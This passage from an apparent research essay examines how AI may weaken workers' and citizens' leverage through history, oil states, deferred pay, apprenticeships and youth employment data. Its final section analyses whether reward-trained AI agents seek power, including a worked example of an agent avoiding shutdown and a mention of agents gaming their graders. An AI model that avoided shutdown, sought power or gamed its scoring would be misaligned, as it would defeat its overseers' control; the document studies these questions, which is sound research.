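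The result reverses if the poor are able to revolt most of the time. If a revolt is possible in nine years out of ten, the landowners have to keep paying, so the labourers average £14.50 and have no need to revolt or to vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state while its parliament still could not appoint ministers. Britain and France, which had weaker labour movements, extended the vote.

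Britain's record fits the theory fairly well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform of 1832, said he meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution". A further reform in 1867, after a recession and riots in Hyde Park, gave working-class voters a majority in every urban constituency. Taxes then rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% in 1927, although the First World War accounts for some of the increase.

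Acemoglu and Robinson accept that other causes contributed, including changing values, parties in search of new supporters and a middle class that wanted power for itself. They think these causes mattered most in giving women the vote. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause anywhere and gives more weight to the need for soldiers. Most European laws on universal suffrage came around major wars, when offering political rights helped leaders raise large armies. AI could weaken either motive by making revolts and mass armies less important. It would have less direct effect on a belief that everyone deserves a vote.

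### Riots against threshing machines

England in 1830 offers a test of what people can achieve after machines take their work. Farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks, by hand. A horse-powered threshing machine let each worker do about five times as much. In August 1830, labourers in Kent began to smash the machines, burn barns and haystacks, and demand money, often in the name of a mythical Captain Swing. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties.

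Caprettini and Voth (2020) examined whether the machines caused the unrest in *Rage against the Machines*. They compared 9,674 parishes, using newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify which ones had machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one.

This comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore also compared parishes by soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had about as much unrest as others before 1830, but farmers there bought fewer machines, and those parishes then had fewer riots.

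By this method, each additional recorded machine led to about six and a half more riots. That estimate is very high compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish, probably because the records miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had an advertisement that mentioned one. If there were about nine real machines for each recorded one, the effect is closer to 0.7 riots per machine.

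The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from industrial towns as in parishes near them. Caprettini and Voth suggest that workers near a town could leave for another job instead of rioting. This evidence is weaker because the soil method doesn't work well in the smaller samples. If the explanation is right, AGI could provoke more unrest than earlier machines did, since it would leave fewer jobs to move to.

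### Whom the riots persuaded

The army put down the Swing riots and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, but the riots still seem to have changed the 1831 general election. Most of the riots took place between that election and the previous one in 1830. The 1831 election was effectively a referendum on a bill to reform Parliament, which the Whigs supported and the Tories opposed.

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and compared the Whigs' share of seats with their earlier results. Each nearby riot raised that share by 0.47 percentage points. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, so this estimate accounts for about 4.5 points of the Whigs' 13.7-point gain. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of the gain to the riots, and their estimates from some other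 methods account for all of it. The same riots don't predict the result in 1830, so they were probably not just concentrated in places that already favoured reform. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no detectable effect.

At most 3% of the English population could vote, so these results show how unrest affected people who already had power, as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory requires. The theory also has support outside England. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that threats of revolution led to democratic reforms in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

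However, the labourers who rioted got no votes from the reform of 1832. It enfranchised better-off householders and tenant farmers, and two years later the new Parliament passed a harsher law on poor relief. Most male farm labourers didn't get the vote until 1884. This fits poorly with Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which a reform that leaves out the poor majority doesn't commit anyone to sharing wealth with them. The voters of 1831 seem to have responded to the threat by making allies of the middle class. Owners of AI who faced unrest might similarly share their gains with officials and police officers instead of with everyone.

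Violence also had less effect on Parliament than on voters. In March 1831, before the election, the House of Commons approved the bill in principle by 302 to 301. Aidt and Franck studied that vote in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* and found that petitions and peaceful public meetings influenced members more than unrest did. They found that riots in towns had some effect but detected none from rural riots. Self-interest mattered too, since members were more likely to support the bill if their county stood to gain seats.

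The Swing rioters had already lost much of their power to withhold labour, at least in winter. They influenced the election by frightening voters, and a government with automated police could take that ability away. People can petition without having jobs, but many leaders of the reform campaign were prosperous townspeople whom politicians had other reasons to please.

### States that can live without taxing workers

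Oil-rich states are the closest existing examples of governments that don't need their people's taxes. Drago and Laine named their "intelligence curse" after the resource curse, a disputed finding about these states. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were more authoritarian, including outside the Middle East. Exporters of other minerals showed the same pattern, but exporters of other commodities did not.

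Ross found at least limited support for three explanations of how oil wealth can hinder democracy. Oil money lets a government keep taxes low and buy support. It also pays for security forces that can repress opponents. Growth based on oil may fail to bring the social changes that usually help democracy, such as better education and more specialised jobs. AI revenue could have the first two effects, and AI that replaced skilled workers would make the third more likely.

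Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil states differ from other states in many ways, and several were monarchies before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800, to see whether it became less democratic as its resource income rose. In general it did not, and in some tests it became more democratic. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites similar evidence from Latin America, where oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it.

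Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that oil began to hinder democracy only in the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. Their reply is persuasive because a government can't live on money it never receives. It also suggests that the danger from AI depends on who collects the revenue. A government that owned its country's data centres would resemble an oil state, while one that failed to tax private AI companies would have little money and would have to please the companies instead.

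Ross's later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), describes robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Even Ross's side of the debate doesn't claim that oil usually destroys democracies. Norway fits this narrower claim. Norwegian men had universal suffrage by 1898 and women by 1913, more than half a century before the country found large amounts of oil in 1969. By then it also had strong unions, independent courts and a professional civil service, which made it hard for any politician to seize the oil money.

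Norway is reassuring about sudden wealth, but it is a weak test of what happens when a government stops needing its people, because most Norwegian adults have jobs and taxes on the rest of the economy still pay for most of the government's budget. The Gulf monarchies are a closer comparison, since they need little tax from their citizens and often rely on foreign workers. They still provide generous public services. Von Knebel suggests that autocracies of this kind might be the most stable, since they would have popular support as well as control. Citizens of an automated state might therefore live comfortably but have almost no say in how it was run.

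### Why pensioners keep their votes

Retired people seem to contradict the idea that political power depends on being needed for work. They can't strike, few armies would take them, and many receive more from the government than they pay in tax. But they can vote, and politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions.

The usual reply is that workers protect pensioners because they expect to become pensioners themselves. If a government halved the state pension, a 50-year-old electrician would lose future income she was counting on, and she might have to support her parents as well. She therefore has reason to oppose the cut, and she has leverage because the country needs electricians. Workers' leverage may also be why pensions exist, since Carvalho argues that rich countries built their welfare states to head off socialist revolution. In a fully automated economy, pensioners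 would have no workers to protect them.

This reply doesn't explain why people who have been too disabled to work since birth also have votes and benefits in many countries, even though few workers expect to join them. Some voters support them out of sympathy or principle. Those motives could survive automation, but supporting 95% of the population would cost more than supporting 2%.

Pensioners also show how well votes can protect people who no longer work, as long as elections still decide who governs. In an automated democracy, almost every voter would depend on public money, so a party that promised to cut it would lose badly. It is less clear whether the people who controlled the machines and the police would accept the result.

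### Whether votes could outlast the leverage that won them

Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that elites can't take votes back, arguing that once poorer people have votes and parties, excluding them becomes difficult. But their own historical account includes a reversal in France, which introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848. New restrictions in 1850 took the vote from 2.8 million men, and Louis Napoleon seized power the next year. Von Knebel cites more recent research, which found that only about a fifth of democracies that start to become more autocratic avoid a complete breakdown.

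In *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), Ben Garfinkel argues that automation could make such reversals common. States have existed for about 5,000 years, but democracy has been widespread for only the last 200 or so. Garfinkel uses Acemoglu and Robinson's work to explain why. Landowners feared democracy because a government could easily divide up their estates. Factories are harder to divide and easier to move abroad, and their owners benefited from public schools and had more to fear from strikes and urban crowds. Industrial elites therefore had less reason than landowners to resist democracy.

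Full automation would reverse much of this, because owners would have less to fear from strikes and crowds and less to gain from public schools. Most people would live on welfare payments or investments, so voters might demand more redistribution, and governments could provide it without disrupting production. Garfinkel concludes that democracy may be limited to a "valley" between industrialisation and widespread automation, and that democracy will more likely than not decline sharply in the long run.

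The economic part of this argument is stronger than the historical part. Many social trends have reversed after two centuries, but others, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have lasted far longer. Nobody has counted how often each happens, so democracy's rarity before 1800 is weak evidence about its chances now. Owners might also have less to fear from voters than Garfinkel expects. Supporting everyone would take only a small share of a much richer country's income, and some owners might rather pay that than risk a conflict.

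Votes can also create new leverage. According to a summary of Aidt and Leon-Ablan's *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?*, petitioning increased after 1832 in places that had gained seats, partly because civic groups there grew stronger. Parties and campaign groups built while people still had jobs might be able to defend elections later, especially if people also held something that owners needed, such as the keys to compute that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

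### Evidence that could settle the question

Different countries will probably lose the three kinds of leverage in different orders, which would help researchers separate their effects. One country might automate most of its offices but keep a conscript army. Another might automate its police and army while most people still had jobs. If elections stayed fair in the first country but not in the second, control over force would seem to matter more than work. The comparison would be stronger if both had been stable democracies beforehand, since an authoritarian government might automate its police because it feared its people.

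The leverage people have because the government needs their taxes would be easier to study. If wage taxes fell from half of a democracy's revenue to a tenth, researchers could see whether the government cut spending on schools and health or restricted voting. If several countries in a row did neither, as with oil-rich Norway, that would be good evidence that institutions can protect people whose taxes the government doesn't need, provided that those people had also lost their jobs.

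Researchers could repeat Aidt and Franck's method much sooner by comparing districts before and after large AI layoffs. They could check whether protests there won votes for parties that promised to share the gains, and whether those parties kept their promises to people who had no prospect of another job. This would show whether displaced workers can still influence a government that needs other workers, but not what happens when a government needs nobody's labour, taxes or military service, because no democracy has ever been in that position.

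## Delayed pay and promotion in human workplaces, and what automation does to them

Employers have leverage over workers too. A worker who expects a raise, a promotion or a pension has reason to follow a manager's orders today, because she could lose them by cheating or leaving. If AI makes those rewards doubtful, employers lose some of this leverage.

### Work that pays off later

The anthropologist James Woodburn, who did fieldwork among the Hadza hunter-gatherers of Tanzania, connected delayed rewards with dependence on other people. In an article that P2P Foundation's *Immediate Return vs. Delayed Return Societies* quotes, he divided societies by how soon people benefit from their work. In "immediate-return" societies, people eat what they hunt or gather within days, store little, and can move to another camp whenever they like. In "delayed-return" societies, which include most farming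 ones, people work for months before their work yields food, and they rely on others to help with the harvest and protect the crop. A son who has spent the spring ploughing his father's field loses his share of the crop if he leaves in June.

Woodburn found almost no differences of wealth or power among the men of six immediate-return societies. Delay is only part of the explanation, because in several of these societies every man also had lethal hunting weapons, which made bullying dangerous. In *Are immediate-return strategies adaptive?*, Layton (2005) also objects that "delayed return" combines separate things, such as technology and control of territory.

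Woodburn made an exception for wage labour, since a farmhand paid every Friday doesn't have to wait for the harvest. If other farms are hiring, he can leave almost as easily as a Hadza hunter leaves a camp. But many employers have reintroduced a delay between work and reward.

### Deferred pay, promotion and dismissal

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), Gary Becker and George Stigler suggested a way to stop officials from taking bribes. A new official would in effect hand over a deposit and get it back at retirement if he had stayed honest. In *Why Is There Mandatory Retirement?* (1979), Edward Lazear applied the idea to ordinary careers. A firm can pay workers less than they produce when they are young and more than they produce when they are older. Anyone who cheats or quits early forfeits the withheld pay. This also explains why firms wanted a fixed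 retirement age, since workers who earned more than they produced would otherwise stay too long.

*Deferred Compensation in Multiperiod Labor Contracts* (2011), by Steffen Huck, Andrew Seltzer and Brian Wallace, reports a laboratory test of Lazear's theory. Participants played firms and workers over three periods. Workers put in more effort when firms offered higher pay later, and in about 70% of cases they chose the effort level that was best for them given the offer. The experiment shows that people understand the incentive, but a three-period game can't show whether they would trust an employer for 20 years.

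Promotion is another delayed reward. Lazear and Sherwin Rosen analysed it as a contest in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981). If two analysts compete for a manager's job worth an extra $200,000 over a career, and working an extra hour each week raises an analyst's chance of winning by one percentage point, that extra work is worth $2,000 to her. The firm only has to judge which analyst did better, which is easier than measuring what each produced. A manager's high salary may therefore be useful mainly because it motivates the people below. If the analysts think the manager's job has only an even chance of surviving automation, the extra work is worth $1,000.

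Employers can also discourage slacking by paying what economists call efficiency wages, which are high enough that dismissal hurts. *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984), by Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz, sets out the standard model. Suppose slacking off is worth $100 a week to a warehouse worker, and her manager would catch her one week in ten. She will work hard only if losing the job would cost her at least $1,000. Dismissal would cost her nothing if she could start an equally good job the next morning. In the model, all firms raise wages to prevent slacking. This leaves some people unemployed, so workers have reason to fear dismissal.

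Peter Cappelli and Keith Chauvin found some support for this in *An Interplant Test of the Efficiency Wage Hypothesis* (1991), which compared plants owned by one large American manufacturer. Plants that paid more relative to local wages dismissed fewer workers for misconduct, though it was unclear whether the better discipline was worth the extra pay.

Automation both strengthens and weakens the threat of dismissal. It leaves fewer jobs elsewhere, which makes dismissal more painful, so employers can pay less and still expect obedience. But a worker has less to lose if her job will end soon anyway. If the warehouse worker earns $50 a week more than she could elsewhere, dismissal costs her $1,000 when the job has 20 weeks left and only $500 when it has ten.

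### When the job may end before the reward arrives

Deferred pay is the most vulnerable of these arrangements because the worker gives up wages years before the firm makes them up. A worker might produce 100 a year for twenty years, earning 70 a year for the first ten and 130 a year for the last ten. Leaving aside any preference for earlier pay, the deal is fair, because she produces and receives 2,000 in total. After ten years, however, she has produced 1,000 and received 700, so the firm owes her 300.

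Suppose she learns at the end of year eight that the firm will automate her job at year ten. The firm already owes her 240, which she will never receive, and each further year at 70 will cost her another 30. If another firm offers her 100 a year, she should leave at once. The threat of dismissal no longer motivates her either, since she would be better off elsewhere. Deferred pay therefore stops working as soon as workers expect automation, even if they are mistaken, and this could happen years before any machine arrives.

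The firm could try to make up for the risk by promising higher later pay. If new recruits think there is an even chance of automation at year ten, and expect to earn 100 a year elsewhere if it happens, the firm has to raise their later pay from 130 to 160 a year to keep the deal fair. But the raise also gives the firm more reason to automate. A machine that did the same work for 100 a year would save the firm 30 a year under the old promise and 60 under the new one.

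Firms normally keep such promises partly to protect their reputations. If a firm dismissed everyone at year ten, new recruits would refuse to start on pay of 70. A firm that expects to need no more recruits has much less to lose by breaking its promises. Elites face the same problem of credible commitment when they promise future payments to the poor.

A contract could solve part of this problem. The firm could agree to pay the worker the 300 if it automates her job, but nothing extra if she quits or cheats, so she would still have a reason to stay and work well. A pension that she keeps even if she quits or cheats would protect her savings but would not give her that incentive. The contract would also work only if a court could tell whether she lost her job to automation or misconduct, and if the firm was still solvent. A similar contract with an AI agent would work only if the agent wanted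 something the firm could withhold.

### Paying for training with routine work

Apprentices also give up pay now for a reward later, but their reward is knowledge. Becker pointed out that firms are reluctant to pay for general training because a rival can hire the worker afterwards. *The AI Becker problem*, a post by the economist Luis Garicano on Silicon Continent, explains that law firms get around this by billing clients for trainees' work. A firm can charge $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts, which covers her salary and pays the firm for training her. If AI reviews the contracts, that income disappears. Garicano's co-author Luis Rayo says in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing".

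Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, compare the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. They calculate that training is at least as profitable as it was before AI if the trained person's output is more than e (about 2.72) times the novice's.

A simplified version of the model shows where e comes from. A junior can leave at any time and sell what she has learned, so the senior teaches her gradually and always holds back enough to make finishing worthwhile. Suppose both discount later income at a continuous rate of 20% a year, so that $100 due in a year is worth about $82 today. A junior with t years left can then know enough to produce at most e^(−0.2t) of a graduate's output, or she would do better to leave. The senior keeps what the junior produces during training. If training lasts T years, the senior's gain, valued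 at the start, is

T × e^(−0.2T)

times a graduate's yearly output. This is largest when T is five years, and a junior with five years to go produces 1/e, or about 37%, of what a graduate does.

AI that outperforms only people below the 37% level makes no difference to this plan, because no junior starts there. If AI is better than that, training has to start at a higher level, and the senior has less left to teach:

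| AI's level, as a share of a graduate's output | Length of training | Senior's gain, in years of a graduate's output |
|---|---|---|
| up to 37% | 5 years | 1.84 |
| 60% | 2.6 years | 1.53 |
| 80% | 1.1 years | 0.89 |
| 95% | 3 months | 0.24 |

If hiring and supervising a junior costs the equivalent of one year of a graduate's output, the senior will still train people when AI is at the 60% level but not when it is at 80%. But AI can also make graduates more productive. If a graduate's output tripled while AI's own output stayed the same, AI at the 80% level would fall to 27%, and five-year training would be profitable again. Rayo describes the outcome as a race between these two effects.

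The expert's job also has to last long enough to reward the training. In this model, a 10% chance each year that AI will make the expertise worthless has the same effect as raising the discount rate to 30%. This lowers the senior's best possible gain from 1.84 to 1.23, even if AI can't yet do any of the junior's work.

Rayo suggests that trainees could agree to work for lower pay after their training, or that governments could subsidise the training. Singapore already refunds up to 90% of wage costs for some certified training. A subsidy would leave trainees free to change jobs, whereas years of lower pay would tie them to one employer more tightly than the old bargain did. The promise of lower-paid work later would also be worth little to an employer who expected to automate the expert's job too.

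Automation could harm training even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) models novices who learn by working beside experts. The novices have no savings, and they can't borrow to pay a better mentor because a lender can't repossess a skill. Suppose ten leading architects each train ten novices, and AI then does enough drafting that each leading architect needs only five. The other 50 novices find jobs with weaker architects who couldn't hire before. There are still 100 entry-level jobs, but the next generation has 50 architects with the leaders' skills instead of 100.

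Output rises at first in Ide's model, and the harm appears later as slower growth. The harm disappears if AI saves the leading architects so much time that they can run twice as many projects and each take on ten novices again. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the harmful outcome better, but so far there are only anecdotal reports that graduates are moving to smaller, less prestigious firms.

### Problems that pass upward

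Firms also have ranks because expert time is scarce. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) describes firms in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable "solvers". In an insurance office, clerks might settle ordinary claims, such as those for broken windscreens, so that a specialist has time for the unusual ones.

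If AI can work alone but has only a clerk's knowledge, it takes over ordinary claims, and some clerks become specialists. The best specialists gain because they can supervise cheap machines. The least knowledgeable clerks lose because they compete with those machines and take their questions to weaker specialists. If AI instead has a specialist's knowledge, some specialists move down to ordinary claims. The least knowledgeable clerks then gain because they can get expert help cheaply, and the most knowledgeable specialists also gain.

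The result changes again if AI can only give advice, whether because of its limits or because of regulation. The least knowledgeable people then gain the most, since AI helps them without competing for their work, but total output is lower than if AI could also work alone. A government that restricted AI to giving advice would therefore increase equality but reduce output.

When clerks bring their hardest problems to an AI, it takes the specialist's place in the hierarchy of knowledge. The hierarchy of authority may not change, since people can still decide whom to hire and dismiss. But a manager who can't judge the AI's answers has little basis for overruling them.

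The model takes people's knowledge as given, so it doesn't explain how a clerk becomes a specialist. If clerks learn by settling ordinary claims, AI at a clerk's level would increase the demand for human solvers while removing the work that trains them. A firm that automated from the bottom up, as Drago and Laine expect, could have nobody to promote after some years.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

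The best-known evidence that this may have begun comes from ADP, an American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones and after adjusting for changes at each firm, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable.

In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use a simpler measure. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Total employment in these firms grew by 6%, so there is no sign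 of mass displacement.

Several details fit the theory of apprenticeship. The gap comes from reduced hiring, and young workers in exposed jobs have not become more likely to leave or be dismissed. Employment fell most where people use AI to do tasks for them, but was flat or rising where they use it mainly to assist them. Entry-level jobs grew more slowly in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, and employment of older workers grew faster in those that rely on experience.

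Firms have cut hiring rather than replacing older workers. Lazear's theory might have suggested the opposite, since a firm that pays older workers more than they produce would save most by replacing them. One reason may be that AI is better at junior work. Another may be that replacing older workers would break a promise of higher pay later in their careers, and cutting hiring does not.

The largest doubt about the payroll evidence concerns education. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, no occupation has more than 35% college graduates, so comparing occupations by exposure partly means comparing graduate with non-graduate jobs. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for this, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. The adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is good at what students learn from books, but it may also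 remove the effect of something else that hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

The pandemic also complicates the timing. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs rose strongly relative to other jobs until mid-2020, then began to fall. But it had returned to its earlier relative level by November 2022 and has since fallen about 17 points further. Interest rates rose shortly before ChatGPT appeared, but adjusting for them hardly changes the result. Remote work is harder to rule out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that it explains little, while Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, find that it accounts for much of the apparent link with AI.

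ADP's clients may also be unusual. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data but 2 points in a large national survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, and recent changes in how the survey weights its answers may explain some of the difference.

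Government employment records show the same pattern as the payroll data. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), published by the US Census Bureau, finds that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the industries most exposed to AI in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Monetary policy may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline, and some of the trends seem to have begun around the start of the pandemic. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* also finds a link between AI exposure and lower employment only among the young, with a slight effect on overall unemployment. Fewer people are moving into highly exposed jobs from outside the workforce, as new graduates often do.

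Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI and matched their answers to official records. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* reports that workers who adopted AI saw no change in earnings or hours. This is good evidence that early AI tools did not harm people who already had jobs. It has less bearing on the American findings, because a survey of people in an occupation leaves out those who never got into it.

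Young Americans have clearly had more trouble getting into exposed occupations, at least at the firms in the payroll data, but it is less clear how much of this is due to AI. The gap kept widening through mid-2026, so a temporary effect of the pandemic is a less likely explanation. Yet the effect of education is large enough that AI could account for half of the gap or less.

### Following the people who were not hired

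Complete national employment records that included age and occupation would show whether ADP's clients are typical and whether young people who missed out at large firms found similar work at new, smaller ones. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need to compare similar employers that adopted it at different times for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. Ideally, a bank would give AI agents to randomly chosen branches first. If those branches then hired fewer trainees than the others, neither remote work nor falling graduate skills could easily explain the difference.

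Even a proven fall in hiring would not show that young workers could no longer become experts. To find out, researchers would have to follow people who turned 22 after ChatGPT's release and see how many held senior jobs at 30 and whom they had learned from. If these workers caught up after a late start, they would have lost a few years of income. Garicano and Rayo's fears would look justified if firms instead began paying steeply rising salaries for a shrinking pool of experienced staff.

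If workers no longer trust promises of later pay, starting pay in exposed jobs should rise and later raises should shrink. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find small changes in this direction. Base pay has grown more slowly for people who stayed with their employer in exposed jobs, and starting pay has risen slightly faster for older recruits. But young recruits, who would wait longest for later pay, show no such pattern, and the data leave out bonuses and company shares, which are common forms of deferred pay.

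## Whether training on delayed reward makes AI agents seek power

Delayed reward in training can shape an AI agent even if the agent doesn't know the reward exists. Researchers dispute whether it also makes agents seek power. A well-known theorem implies that most far-sighted agents would seek power, but it describes ideal agents. The best experiments on trained agents have measured a narrower tendency to do whatever the agent expects to score well.

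### Learning from a reward at the end

Reinforcement learning usually aims to maximise a discounted sum of rewards:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. A reward of 1 that arrives 50 steps later counts for about 0.005 if γ is 0.9 and about 0.6 if γ is 0.99.

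A high discount factor makes the late reward matter, but it doesn't show which of the earlier steps led to it. Researchers call working this out the credit assignment problem. Suppose an agent tries to fix a software bug 100 times, taking about 50 steps each time, and a program scores only the final result. A simple training method makes every step of a successful attempt slightly more likely and every step of a failed one slightly less likely. If the agent reads the error log in half of its attempts, and succeeds in 30 of those 50 but only 20 of the others, training makes reading the log more likely 30 times and less likely 20 times, so the agent does it more often. Renaming a variable doesn't affect the result, so over many attempts the increases and decreases roughly cancel out. In only ten attempts, though, luck could easily make renaming look useful.

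Rare success may slow an agent's learning more than late reward does. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) analyses a simplified learner and attributes slow learning to how few outcomes earn any reward, rather than to the delay before it arrives. An agent that fixes the bug one time in ten has successes to learn from, even if each takes 1,000 steps, while an agent that succeeds one time in ten million has almost none. Developers can make early success more likely by starting with easier bugs. In the paper's model, variation between tasks can have a similar effect without anyone planning it, because early changes to the learner raise its chance of hitting the target later.

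### Why scorable work comes first

Training on results takes a very large number of scored attempts. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, puts the scale of current training at about a million environments, which are tasks with built-in scoring. Reflection AI, one of Lambert's examples, ran more than 100 million attempts over four weeks to train its model Beam, using at least 1.7 times as much chip time as it had used to teach the model to predict text. If a person took ten minutes to score each attempt, 100 million attempts would keep more than 8,000 people busy for a year, whereas a program that runs software tests can score an attempt in seconds.

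This helps explain why agents improved first at programming and mathematics. A coding task with 1,000 steps can be over within an hour. It may take a year to learn whether a manager hired the right person, and even then nobody knows how the other candidates would have done.

AI may therefore take over jobs in an order that has little to do with their rank. A well-paid programmer whose work comes with automatic tests could be easier to replace than a receptionist who calms angry visitors. Many senior managers would also keep their jobs longer, because nobody can score their judgement quickly.

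### Why far-sighted agents would keep their options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed a version of the verbal argument for power-seeking mathematically. They studied optimal policies, which are rules of behaviour that collect the highest possible discounted reward, and asked which actions would be optimal for most of the goals an agent might have.

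Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a passage that leads to three end states. Shutdown and the end states are permanent, and each gives a fixed reward at every step. The five rewards, for shutdown, the passage and each end state, are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

If the agent's discount factor is near 0, only the next step matters, so the agent compares shutdown with the passage itself. Each has the higher reward half the time, so the agent enters the passage half the time. If the discount factor is near 1, the single step in the passage hardly matters. The agent goes to whichever permanent state has the highest reward, and three of the four lie through the passage, so it enters three quarters of the time. For any discount factor, the chance is

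½ + γ/4

which gives 62.5% when γ is 0.5 and 72.5% when it is 0.9. Per step, the passage is worth (1 − γ) times its own reward plus γ times the best end state's reward. Those two rewards average ½ and ¾. Because shutdown's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the chance that it falls below the passage's value equals that value.

Turner and colleagues define a state's power as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. In this example, the passage has a power of ¾ and shutdown has ½. Their theorem doesn't require every reward value to be equally likely. If a far-sighted agent prefers shutdown under some set of rewards, swapping shutdown's reward with that of any of the three end states produces a set under which it prefers the passage. Goals that favour the passage therefore outnumber goals that favour shutdown by three to one. With 99 end states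 instead of three, the agent would avoid shutdown 99% of the time. Similar reasoning applies to many larger environments in which someone can switch the agent off.

An option can give agents more power and still be chosen less often. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains a counterexample that can be pictured as a building with a corridor and a side door. The corridor leads to three rooms, and the side door leads more directly to two of them. The corridor has more power, ¾ against ⅔, because it keeps all three rooms within reach. But an agent that already knows which room it wants takes the shortest route there, which is through the side door two times out of three.

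### From ideal agents to trained ones

In the theorem, the reward function describes what the agent wants, but reward in training is a score used to change the agent, which may end up wanting something else or nothing in particular. Turner made this point in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run right, and kept doing so when the coin was elsewhere. Turner and colleagues had left extending the theorem from optimal policies to trained ones for future work.

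Two features of training weaken the link further. Developers choose which results to reward, so the goals they train aren't chosen at random. If they consistently reward an agent for shutting down on request, the number of other possible goals matters much less. Training also scores only what happens during a task. If an agent gets its score after an hour and then starts afresh, chips it could use next month add nothing to that score, so training doesn't directly reward acquiring them. But extra computing time during that hour might well raise the score, and an agent that learned to grab it during tasks could carry the habit into other situations, though the theorem doesn't show whether it would.

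Philosophers have also questioned how much the theorem shows about ideal agents. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) found that agents with random desires would lean towards choices that leave them more options later, but not towards gathering resources in general. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to the idea that power is useful for most goals, and proves a version of it without assuming that agents maximise discounted rewards. But it also proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing its goals. For example, if an agent must choose between $1 million and the plans of a chip factory, each would allow it to do things that the other would not, so knowing that power is useful doesn't help predict the choice.

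The prediction is stronger when one option offers nearly absolute power. Control of almost everything would let an agent achieve almost any goal, so an observer could expect the agent to seek it without knowing the agent's goal. Present-day agents rarely face such choices, so how they behave now is weak evidence about what they would do if they could take control.

Even an agent that would benefit from power might not pursue it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the usual argument that AI will cause catastrophe confuses what would help an agent reach a goal with what the agent will do. A shopkeeper could use her neighbour's savings, but she doesn't steal the money because she also cares about her neighbour. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that an AI agent would care so little about other things that it would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity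 to gain power.

This objection is sound but only partly reassuring. People have many goals because of how they evolved and grew up. An agent trained on millions of scored tasks might also have many goals, or it might care about little except its score. Experiments have begun to test the second possibility.

### How o3 responded to beliefs about its grader

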